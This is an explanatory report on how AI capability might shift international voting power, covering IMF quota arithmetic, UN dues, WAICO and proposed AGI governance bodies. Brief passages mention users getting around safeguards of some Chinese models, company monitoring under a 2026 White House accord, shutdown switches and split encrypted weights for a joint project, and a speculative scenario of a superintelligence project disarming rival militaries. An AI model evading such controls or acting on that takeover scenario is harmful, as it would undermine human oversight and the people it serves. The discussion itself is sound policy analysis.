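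Some governments want to reduce that dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should cooperate so they do not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. The next month, Canada and Germany agreed to work together on AI and computing infrastructure. Australia is preparing a law that would place six safety duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI, with a regulator that could impose large penalties, according to EconoTimes. It has not set a date for introducing the law.

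### Which of these can bind anyone?

The rules with the most force come from governments that can deny companies something they want. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue on developers of general-purpose models. American export controls apply to foreign companies that use American technology, and can also cover models. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, mentions export licenses that Washington briefly required for foreign access to Anthropic's models.

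| Body or rule | Can it bind anyone? | Share of world AI compute in the states involved |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | 100% |
| UN Security Council | Every UN member, unless a permanent member vetoes | At least 82% |
| WAICO | Not in force when China approved it | 10% in China, plus small amounts elsewhere |
| G7 code of conduct | No | At least 72% |
| Pax Silica | No | At least 72% |
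| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, once in force | Under 18% without the United States |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Under 18% |
| American export controls | Companies that use American technology | 72% |

Bodies with broad membership have little power over AI, and the rules that do have power come from governments that most of the people affected cannot vote for. The EU at least shares the decision among 27 countries. A law needs the support of 55 percent of them, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, and a majority in the European Parliament. Non-members such as the United States and China have no vote, though their companies must comply or leave the EU market.

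Magliveras thinks WAICO could also adopt binding principles without a new treaty. But China would be the only member bound by them that has a large share of compute, and it can already regulate its own companies.

### Rival camps or a division of labor?

The UN only partly fits the definition of bypass, because governments never made important decisions on AI there. The effect is similar, though, because the United States prefers export controls and bilateral deals to any forum where other states could outvote it. There has been no accommodation either. None of these bodies has given a state more formal voice because it leads in AI, and the leading state has not asked for more.

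WAICO is the best candidate for a rival order, and experts disagree about how seriously to take it. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information seem normal. He thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing other bodies, since its members can carry its ideas into the UN. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already ran with individual countries. Both could be right, since Caster is writing about long-term aims and Blablová about present activities.

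Countries currently seem to be joining different AI bodies for different purposes more than splitting into two camps. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which works through the OECD. Kenya is in the network of testing institutes, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention. These countries can use the Chinese organisation for training and the Western ones for testing or legal standards. They can also run leading Chinese models on American chips, because anyone can download the models.

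Chinese AI models may spread China's influence further than WAICO's Council does. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, writes in the same collection that Chinese companies want their freely available models to become the global default, especially where cost matters more than the best performance. But companies earn little from models that anyone can copy, and Chinese developers are already in a price war. Blablová expects countries that install models and data centers to adopt the standards that come with them. She also cites studies in which users could get around the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of Western ones, so stricter testing through WAICO would benefit people well beyond its members.

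Kenya can therefore train officials in Shanghai, test models with the United Kingdom and buy chips from American companies. It would have to choose between the United States and WAICO if the United States sold chips only to countries that stayed out of WAICO, or if WAICO adopted standards that American systems could not meet. The chip rule of January 2025 shows that the United States can set such conditions without consulting the buyers.

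## What would today's voting rules do if AI moved economic weight?

A lead in AI can change a country's formal voting power only after it changes something the voting rules count, which at the IMF is mainly output. The IMF's quota formula can therefore show roughly what would happen to votes if AI moved much of the world economy to the United States or China, or raised output everywhere. The output shares used here are illustrations, not forecasts.

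### From output to votes

The starting figures come from the IMF's *2020 Quota Data Update* (2021), which uses data through 2018. On the IMF's blended measure, the United States had 21.2 percent of world output and China had 16.2 percent. Newer data would change the results only a little. With data through 2022, Colodenco and colleagues put the United States' calculated quota at 14.8 percent rather than 14.9, and China's at 14.6 percent rather than 13.4, so the figures for China below are slightly low.

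Suppose the US share of output rises to 40 percent, every other country's share shrinks in proportion, and the formula's other variables stay the same.

1. Output has half the weight, so it contributes 0.5 × 40, or 20.
2. Openness, variability and reserves contribute 0.3 × 13.4 + 0.15 × 11.2 + 0.05 × 1.1, or about 5.8, which makes 25.8 in total.
3. Compression reduces this to 25.8 to the power of 0.95, or 21.9.
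4. The other members' compressed figures add up to about 72.5. The US share of the total is 21.9 ÷ (21.9 + 72.5), or about 23 percent of quotas.
5. Quotas determine about 94.5 percent of votes, and members divide the rest equally, so the United States would have about 22 percent of the votes.

The table shows what the same steps produce for each illustration if members apply the formula to all quotas. The figures are percentages of the world or IMF total.

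| Illustration | US output | US quota | US votes | China's output | China's quota | China's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| United States rises to 40 percent | 40 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| United States rises to 70 percent | 70 | 37 | 35 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| China rises to 40 percent | 15 | 12 | 12 | 40 | 24 | 23 |
| Output grows equally everywhere | 21 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 13 | 13 |

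Before compression, a country's quota share rises by about half as much as its share of world output. If the United States had 70 percent of world output, its quota share would be 41 percent before compression and 37 percent after.

If the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, the US economy would have to grow by about 13 percent a year for a decade to reach 40 percent of world output, and about 28 percent to reach 70 percent. China would need about 17 percent a year to reach 40 percent. A 70 percent share is close to Davidson's estimate in the Forethought essay.

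### If the United States pulls ahead

The United States would need only a slightly larger share of world output to keep its veto under the IMF's quota formula. If it had about 23.5 percent instead of 21, its calculated share of the votes would pass 15 percent. Even a modest American lead in AI could therefore make Washington more willing to let the formula decide quotas.

A larger share of the votes would not strengthen the United States' veto, since a member with 16 percent can block an 85 percent decision as well as one with 35 percent can. But it would help the United States win ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. It now needs allies with about 34 percent of the votes to win these, and with 35 percent of its own it would need allies with only about 15 percent. It could also block on its own the decisions that require 70 percent, such as those on the interest the IMF charges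 borrowers.

A country's voting power is not proportional to its share of votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a finding by Dennis Leech, an economist who studies weighted voting, that the United States had much more power at the IMF than its share of votes suggests. According to the paper, the US would also lose the most power if members raised the majority required for decisions.

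Under the formula, other members' quota shares would fall much less than their shares of world output. If the United States produced 70 percent of world output, China would produce 6 percent but have a calculated quota of 9 percent, well above its actual 6.4 percent. If members then distributed a 50 percent quota increase according to the formula, China's actual share would rise to about 7.4 percent, even though its share of output had fallen by more than half. The 27 EU countries would produce under 7 percent of world output but have a calculated quota of about 19 percent, still enough for a joint veto. Much of that gap comes from their trade with one another, which the formula counts toward openness.

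### If China pulls ahead

On the blended measure, China would need about 22 percent of world output for its calculated votes to pass 15 percent and give it a veto. Its share was about 18.6 percent in the data through 2022. AI could close that gap without changing the world economy very much, and ordinary growth might eventually do it.

In practice the change would take longer, because members normally apply the formula only to new quotas. Suppose China reached 40 percent of output and members twice raised total quotas by half, using the formula to divide each increase.

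| | US votes (%) | China's votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| After the first increase | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| After the second increase | 13.9 | 15.3 |

The United States would fall just below the 15 percent needed for a veto after the first increase, and China would gain a veto after the second. The US result is so close to the threshold that a small change in the data could reverse it. The US government would still have to approve an increase that might end its veto while its main rival was overtaking it, so it would probably refuse.

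If AI shifted economic weight toward China, China might have 40 percent of world output but 6 percent of IMF votes. The IMF would need China's money more than ever, even as China became less dependent on the fund.

### If the gains spread widely

Calculated quotas depend on countries' shares, so they would not change if every economy grew at the same rate. Slightly unequal growth would have little effect. If AI raised US output by 5 percent and everyone else's by 2 percent, the US calculated quota share would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

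Widely spread gains could still matter if they let large poorer countries catch up. India had 4.7 percent of world output in the same data. If its share doubled, its calculated quota would rise from 3.4 to about 5.5 percent, roughly twice its actual quota of 2.7 percent. Members could accommodate that without ending anyone's veto, though several European countries would fall in the ranking.

Widely spread growth helps the poorest members only if they grow faster than the average. If they grow more slowly, they may lose votes even as their citizens become much richer.

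### If the other variables move too

Openness, variability and reserves would not stay fixed during such a large shift. Openness matters most because it has 30 percent of the weight.

No country can have more than half of world openness, because every payment from one country to another counts once for the payer and once for the recipient. If the United States produced 70 percent of world output and reached that limit, its calculated quota would be about 47 percent. If it replaced its foreign suppliers with robots and its share of world openness fell to 5 percent, the quota would be about 34 percent. A country that used AI to become self-sufficient would therefore lose some of its claim to votes, but not much.

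Variability could rise if a boom in AI investment made money surge into and out of a country. Because the measure covers 13 years, a single boom would affect it for a long time, even if the country was no more likely to need a loan. Variability accounts for 87 percent of the calculated share of Iceland, a small economy that had a severe banking crisis in 2008, according to Colodenco and colleagues.

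Reserves have only 5 percent of the weight, but they favor China, which held 28 percent of the world's reserves in the IMF's data. The United States held 1 percent because it issues the currency that other countries hold as reserves. If China sold AI services or robots abroad and saved the proceeds as reserves, each additional 10 percentage points of world reserves would add half a percentage point to its total before compression.

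### Who could stop each result

The 85 percent rule would let the countries that stood to lose voting share block either shift. The United States could stop a China-led shift alone. The euro area and Britain together, or the ten BRICS members together, could stop a US-led one.

Members could also use special allocations, as they did in 2010. According to *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024), a note from Brazil's G20 presidency, members divided 60 percent of that year's quota increase by the formula and 40 percent by special allocations. They aimed to close emerging economies' gaps by proportionally twice as much as advanced economies' gaps, and they protected the poorest members. A similar agreement would do more for a rising China or India than for a rising United States.

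Special allocations could let members respond to AI faster than the formula would. But members would still have to agree to cut the shares of overrepresented countries, which G20 Brazil identifies as the main obstacle. If members also read the IMF's limit on "excessive change" as 2.4 percentage points per review, the amount China gained in 2010, China would need eight reviews to reach 24 percent, the last in 2063.

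### How slowly votes would follow

The formula averages output over three years, and its data are old. The September 2025 update used data through 2023 (IMF 2025). Suppose the US share of output is 21 percent in 2029, 27 percent in 2030, 34 percent in 2031 and 40 percent in 2032. A review ending in December 2033 would probably use the 2029–2031 average, about 27 percent. If the resulting reform took as long as the last redistribution, it would take effect in January 2039, based on output from about eight years earlier.

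The 2010 reform took 61 months from the governors' approval to its entry into force. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 110-fold in 61 months. Growth has slowed from its 2023 rate and may slow again, but even at one doubling every 18 months, the increase would be about tenfold.

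Growth in compute changes the balance of power only if it is uneven, but fast growth makes the existing distribution matter less. If the total stock of compute grew 110-fold, the chips in use at the start would make up less than 1 percent of it at the end, even if none had worn out. The final distribution would depend almost entirely on who had bought chips in the meantime. By contrast, when IMF members raise quotas by half, two-thirds of the new total still follows the old distribution.

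Even uncontroversial changes can take years at the IMF. The 2023 quota increase left every member's share the same, yet it was still pending in October 2026, 34 months after members had agreed to it. In April, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had said she was optimistic that the US Congress would approve it that year, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). When the IMF extended the deadline for consent in May, it also extended the period for members to accept their increases from 2010.

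Adjusting votes slowly has some advantages if a shift in economic weight is temporary. A lead in AI may last only a few years if rivals copy the technology, and votes are hard to take back. If members had given Japan votes in 1990 based on forecasts that it would become the largest economy, they would now have an even larger correction to make. But votes would adjust just as slowly to a permanent shift.

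### Where output counts for more, or not at all

The World Bank's formula gives output 80 percent of the weight. If the United States had 70 percent of world output, that would contribute 56 points to its calculated share, before counting its contributions to the fund for the poorest countries. If its votes rose to match, it could win any ordinary vote alone. But other members would first have to give up their rights to buy new shares, and few would do so to create a bank that one country controlled.

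A change in output would have no direct effect on the UN Security Council. In the IMF's data, Britain, France and Russia together produce 8.5 percent of world output and hold three of the five vetoes. If the United States reached 70 percent of world output, those three would produce about 3 percent and still hold three vetoes. If India doubled its share of output, it would produce more than all three combined, but it would still need a Charter amendment under Article 108 to gain a permanent seat.

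Each state has 0.5 percent of the votes in the General Assembly, and would keep that share after any of these shifts. Consensus bodies such as the WTO and NATO would not change formally, since Luxembourg can block a decision as effectively as a country with 70 percent of world output. But members would be more afraid of losing the leading economy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in October 2026 that the IMF must speak out about other countries' trade and currency policies "or risk being sidelined," according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*. A larger economy would make such warnings more credible.

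### The ceiling on UN dues

The UN bases its members' dues on national income and reduces them for poorer countries, but no member pays more than 22 percent of the regular budget. In 2000, under American pressure, the General Assembly lowered this ceiling from 25 percent, and other members make up the difference. The United States pays the full 22 percent and China now pays about 20.

The ceiling saves the United States little today but would save it much more if AI made the country far richer. The table leaves out the reductions for poorer countries to keep the arithmetic simple.

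| US share of world income | US share of dues | Other members' dues per dollar of income, compared with the US |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 1.2 times as much |
| 40% | 22% | 2.4 times as much |
| 70% | 22% | 8 times as much |

If the United States had 70 percent of world income, it would owe about $2.4 billion of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026 without the ceiling. With the ceiling, it would owe about $760 million, and countries with the other 30 percent of world income would pay the rest.

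The ceiling would limit China's dues too. If China had 40 percent of world income and the United States 20, China would pay 22 percent of the dues. Dividing the remaining 78 percent among the other countries by income would give the United States 26 percent, so the ceiling would apply to it as well. All other countries would then have 40 percent of the income and pay 56 percent of the dues.

Members could raise the ceiling when they next revise the scale of dues, which they do every three years, and no state could veto the change. But a member can refuse to pay, as the United States has often done. A ceiling also protects the UN, which could hardly survive a dispute with a country that paid 70 percent of its budget. So a rapid gain from AI would make the leading country richer without giving the UN a proportionate share of the new money.

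### What output does not measure

A country's output is the value produced on its territory, which can differ greatly from what its companies earn. Suppose a German factory adds 100 units of value with the help of American AI systems, and 40 of those units go to an American company. If the company collects the 40 as a license fee, 60 count as German output and 40 as American. If it owns the factory and takes the 40 as profit, all 100 count as German. The company receives the same amount either way, but the United States has a claim to more votes in the first case.

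If the American company sold its license through an Irish subsidiary that owned the software, the 40 units would count as Irish output instead. Ireland's recorded output jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved such assets there. Ireland also had the largest rise in its calculated quota of any member in the IMF's 2020 update, and openness accounts for more than 60 percent of that quota. AI profits booked in Ireland could therefore add to its votes even if the companies and their chips stayed elsewhere.

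Davidson raises the possibility of American companies gradually buying most of the world's physical capital. The IMF's formula would still count each factory's output in the country where it is located. This would be partly accurate, since a government can tax or seize a factory on its own territory. But if a country's economy depended on AI systems that a foreign company could switch off, its votes would overstate its independence.

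The UN bases dues on national income, which counts profits from foreign factories in the country of their owners. National income would reflect an American gain from those factories better than output does, but the United States would pay the same because of the ceiling on dues.

Free AI models create the opposite problem. A Chinese company that lets anyone download its model may earn almost nothing from it, so the model adds little to China's output. If a Brazilian company uses the model to cut costs, the gain counts toward Brazil's output. China's influence over the technology could grow quickly with little effect on its calculated quota.

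The IMF's quota formula also leaves out financial power. In *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* (2024), Hung Tran, a former IMF deputy director, argues that capital flows now matter more for financial stability than trade, which is mostly what the formula's openness variable reflects. Tran adds that the formula gives the United States a tiny share of reserves, although its central bank can supply dollars to other countries in a crisis. By that standard, the formula understates American importance even without advanced AI.

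The IMF's members could add compute to the quota formula. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the compute from chips acquired since 2022 and China has 10 percent. If compute replaced reserves in the formula, with the same 5 percent weight, those shares would raise the US calculated quota from 15 to about 18 percent and lower China's from 13.4 to about 12.6 percent. That would protect the American veto, so the US government might support the change. But quotas are meant to reflect how much a member can lend and how much it may need to borrow, and a country's stock of chips is a poor guide to either.

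For the same reason, it makes sense for the IMF's formula to leave out military and cyber capability. Not measuring these capabilities matters more for the Security Council, whose founders chose permanent members largely for their military strength but wrote no rule for reassessing it. AI could change that strength before it changed economic output much. A government could use a small part of its compute to find weaknesses in other countries' networks or direct drone swarms, and neither would greatly increase its output. Governments also keep cyber capability secret, and demonstrating it may reveal the weakness it exploits, which the target can then repair.

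Under a formula based on output, a country could raise its calculated quota by attacking a rival. A cyberattack that shut down the rival's factories and banks for long enough would lower the rival's share of world output and raise the attacker's.

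## Could a new body tie voice to AI capability in advance?

The IMF's members would have to change their quota formula to make AI capability count toward votes, but a new body could choose its own measure from the start. The World AI Cooperation Organization gives every member one vote, but researchers have proposed designs in which states would get a say by contributing money, chips or access to their data centers. Most of these designs concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means much the same as advanced AI. No government has adopted any of them.

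### A joint project modelled on INTELSAT

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a leading state can share an important technology and still keep most of the control, as the United States did with satellites in the 1960s. A later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns this idea into a draft treaty. Forethought calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

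The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would pay in proportion to their shares.

| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the project's rules, including non-members | 10% |
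| Later investors, both countries and companies | 23% |

Members would also agree not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI and would pay for training runs several times larger than any company would otherwise attempt.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could own shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and those votes were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and the founders' agreement would be the only real check. The United States would still need five other founders to agree, so any four of the others could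 stop a major decision.

The United States would gain money, foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and a near-monopoly on AGI. To stop the United States from leaving with the technology, Forethought proposes putting half the data centers in other founders' territory and giving every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut down all the data centers. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders would have to consent to decrypt them.

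These physical safeguards would restrain the United States more than its allies' 15 percent of the votes would. But they are untested, and Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible. Someone has to decrypt a model before running it, so the protection would be weakest in the American data centers running the model.

### A 40 percent cap, recalculated every year

Suppose an AI project with five members recalculated votes each year from what members paid. It also copied INTELSAT's rule, which capped each member at 40 percent of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. Suppose B pays 10 a year, and C and D pay 5 each.

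| Year | Leader pays | Leader's votes | A pays | A's votes | B's votes | Votes of C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40% | 20 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 2 | 60 | 40% | 40 | 35.8% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 120 | 40% | 40 | 28.9% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 40% | 40 | 40% | 10% | 5% |

In year 1 the leader pays 60 percent of the total. Its votes are capped at 40 percent, so the other four members split the remaining 20 points and gain 5 each. When member A doubles its payment in year 2, its share of the votes rises by almost 11 points at the next adjustment, and nobody has to negotiate or ratify anything. At the IMF, China waited more than five years to gain 2.3 points.

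In year 3 the leader doubles its payment but gains no votes. The payment does increase the excess, which raises the smallest members' votes and lowers those of another member, A.

Year 4 shows a flaw in the rule. The leader cuts its payment by two-thirds but keeps 40 percent of the votes, while the project's budget falls from 180 to 100. A leading state at the cap gains no votes by paying more and could spend the money on its own AI instead. INTELSAT partly avoided this problem by separating profits from votes. Its operating agreement, available from the Cypriot legal database CyLaw, gave each investor a financial interest equal to its investment share, so money above the cap still earned a return. That return would be a poor substitute for votes if a state wanted control more than profit.

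The treaty, whose text is published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, adjusted seats as well as votes. Every year members reset the minimum investment needed for a seat, aiming for a board of about twenty. Five or more small members from one region could also share a governor, however little they had invested. An AI body could copy both rules.

### Buying a say in the companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that foreigners could gain influence by buying shares in the companies that build AGI. Private investors, pension funds and governments around the world could buy them, perhaps with a 20 percent limit for any one country.

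In Bostrom's illustration, a company would have three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the classes with more votes would be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. Suppose the company issued 900 shares of the first class, 99 of the second and one of the third. The third-class share would earn a thousandth of the profits but carry 1,000 of the 2,890 votes, or 35 percent. Broad ownership would therefore spread the profits but not necessarily control.

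Influence would also be expensive. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 1 percent stake in Anthropic alone would cost more than $20 billion.

The United States would not have to join anything. It would keep the companies, tax them, and could still ban unsafe products. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Breaking that promise would hurt rich and influential American shareholders, and other governments could respond by seizing data centers on their territory. But American law already lets the government block foreign stakes in sensitive companies or limit their voting rights. Bostrom also accepts that the government might restrict foreign sales of the best AI, so shareholders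 abroad could own part of a company whose best AI they could not buy.

Bostrom defends the model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. If the US government owned the only AGI project and all Americans had equal stakes, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. For ownership of shares in general, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison assumes that people will own AI companies as widely as they own other companies. A LessWrong commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that the plan would legitimise the extra influence of founders and early investors, and wanted to dilute their holdings first.

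### An inspectorate like the IAEA

Other proposals would leave AI development to companies and governments and create an agency to inspect them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) traces the idea of an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when academics, companies and the UN Secretary-General raised it. The agency would monitor AI companies and their large computing clusters directly. A milder alternative would only certify whether each country regulates AI adequately.

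Proposals differ on who would run the agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's plan for an agency convened by the UN. The United States and China would begin negotiating it immediately and open it by 2028. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with an Executive Council modelled on the IAEA's board. The Council would appoint the agency's head, set the budget and approve inspections that one country requests of another. The draft takes these "challenge inspections" from the treaty banning chemical weapons, under which no government requested one in the first 25 years.

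Each state on the IAEA's board has one vote, although some hold their seats because of their nuclear technology. If an AI agency copied this, a state could gain a seat by leading in AI, but no extra votes. Members would contribute information and access to their data centers. The leading state would be assured that rivals were not secretly training dangerous systems, without having to share its own technology.

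Little would stop the leading state from leaving a new AI agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most of the IAEA's inspections, lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency could ask chip suppliers to cut off a state that left, but that threat would work better against a country that imports chips than against the one whose companies design them. It would also depend heavily on factories in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a UN member, but the IAEA already inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

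Critics doubt that the nuclear model fits AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Defenders reply that the IAEA also started small. Its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. That growth took decades, and an AI agency might not have that long.

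### A pool of middle powers

Countries without a leading AI developer could pool their money and chips. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI," after the European aircraft maker that several governments backed against American competitors. It sees the idea mainly as a threat that could push the United States into a joint project.

A new body could divide votes among its members in several ways. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, richer countries pay more but each member has one vote. ITER, an international project to develop nuclear fusion, weights votes by contribution. According to Forethought, the European Union has about 45 percent of ITER's votes and no other member has more than about 10 percent, but members must agree unanimously on the budget, new members and treaty amendments.

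Scale is the main difficulty. Countries other than the United States and China have less than 18 percent of the world's compute combined, at most a quarter of the American total, and US companies own some of it. European governments faced a similar problem in the 1960s. They considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised that their technology was not good enough, and negotiated with the United States instead. They gained some benefit by bargaining as a bloc.

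Allies are in a better position now than they were then, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its chips. They could use that advantage only if a pool held together, and Washington could weaken it by offering one member early access to American models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites the analyst Leicht, who thinks that pursuing national AI sovereignty would leave middle powers on a "permanent periphery." A pool would address part of that criticism by avoiding a dozen small national projects, but only if its members accepted shared control.

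### How could companies be represented?

Most of these designs give votes to states, although five US companies own 71 percent of the world's compute. Two existing organisations give companies a place of their own.

Each country in the International Labour Organization (ILO) sends four delegates to the yearly conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, so an American employer can vote against the American government. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards, admits companies as "sector members" for a yearly fee. These companies help write the standards and can take part in adopting some of them, but only states vote on treaties and the budget.

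The ILO's rule would give AI companies real votes, but not in proportion to their compute. Its 187 member countries have four votes each, and all American developers together would have one of the 748. Every country has employers but few have a leading AI developer, so most company delegates would represent businesses that buy AI. If company votes were weighted by compute instead, five companies from one country would control the company group. Workers' delegates would at least provide a counterweight that no other design for an AI body includes.

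The ITU's rule, which lets companies take part without voting, suits an inspectorate better. Companies know the most about how their models work, and they can share this knowledge without having a say in whether inspectors visit them. They could still ignore decisions they disliked unless their own governments enforced them. Any AI body therefore depends on the companies' home governments, above all that of the United States.

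The United States has so far preferred an arrangement of its own. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they promised:

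1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding," and Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start." The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them a good deal of informal voice. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of compute, did not sign. Other governments have no say in the accord, though incidents involving the signatories' models have affected people outside the United States, including in Australia.

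An international body could build on the accord by recognising its auditors or asking for their reports. That would be quicker than writing new rules, but foreign governments would then rely on auditors the companies had hired.

### Measuring capability and leaving people out

A rule that ties votes to AI capability needs a way to measure that capability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, while AI capability has no physical equivalent. Compute is the nearest substitute, but estimates of smuggled chips vary more than fivefold, and Chinese developers are only months behind American ones despite having about a seventh of the compute.

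The problem is smaller for a joint project, which can base votes on the money its members pay. A rich country with little AI of its own could then buy influence, which is reasonable if money is what the project needs. An inspectorate that reserved seats for the "most advanced" states would have no such simple measure, and its members would probably negotiate which states qualify, as the IAEA's do.

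Any such rule would also exclude most people. The nine founders in the INTELSAT-style plan have about 9 percent of the world's population and would own 67 percent of the project. Forethought admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust, but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country. Bostrom makes a similar comparison, noting that a project run by the US government would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity.

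Both replies are convincing only if American control is the realistic alternative. They also concern money more than influence. Forethought would reserve 10 percent of its project for all countries that follow the rules, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 percent, less than the 1 percent investment needed for a board seat. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier proposal for a single international AI laboratory, would let many countries join and share the benefits but admit few of them to the most advanced research.

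Requiring a second majority could give excluded countries a say in decisions as well as dividends. The International Seabed Authority's council divides its members into groups with different interests, and a major decision needs two-thirds of the council and a majority in each group. An AI body could require both a majority of weighted votes and a majority of member states, so that small countries could not outvote the leading country and it could not act against most of them. But the United States never joined the Seabed Authority, so it might also refuse to join this body.

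### Would a clear leader share?

A state that expects to win the AI race may see no reason to give anyone else votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues, in what it calls a speculative scenario, that the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be able to disarm every other military and decide what happens next. To a government that believed this, even a 52 percent share could look like a bad deal. In February 2026 the American delegation to India's AI summit rejected global governance and offered allies American technology instead, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

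Forethought replies that the United States shared control of INTELSAT without serious foreign pressure, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and that the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. This argument is good while American companies need foreign suppliers, but it will weaken if AI and robots replace those suppliers. Rivalry with China could also push the United States toward secrecy instead of sharing, because advanced AI has much more military value than a telephone satellite.

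### Agreeing before a leader emerges

Bargaining may be easier while nobody knows who will lead. Suppose two states are competing to develop advanced AI. Without an agreement, the race wastes 20 of a possible 100, leaving the winner with 80 and the loser with nothing. With an agreement, the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. A state that gives itself an even chance of winning expects 40 from the race and 50 from the agreement, so it should sign. A state that puts its chance at 90 percent expects 72 from the race and 58 from the agreement, so it should refuse. Signing is the better choice only for a state that puts its chance below two-thirds.

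Confidence alone can therefore prevent a deal. If two states each think they have a 70 percent chance of leading, both will refuse, although they cannot both be right. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and a lead of several months in models, so its government may already be too confident to agree. It is less clear who will lead in robots or in using AI across the economy, so an agreement on those might be easier to reach.

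INTELSAT's founders reached a quick deal by leaving the permanent rules for later. The Europeans accepted this because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought's draft treaty would also be temporary, with final terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045. If the American lead grew before then, the allies would be weaker when they renegotiated. They would do better to secure their permanent share at the start.

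Early agreement does not guarantee that the strongest state will take part. Governments set up the Seabed Authority before commercial deep-sea mining was possible, and the United States still stayed out. Timing is also a problem for AI. Forethought thinks governments are more likely to accept a joint project, and to make serious threats to get one, if they believe an explosive advance in AI is close. By then they may have a good idea of who will lead. Forethought therefore wants detailed plans ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.
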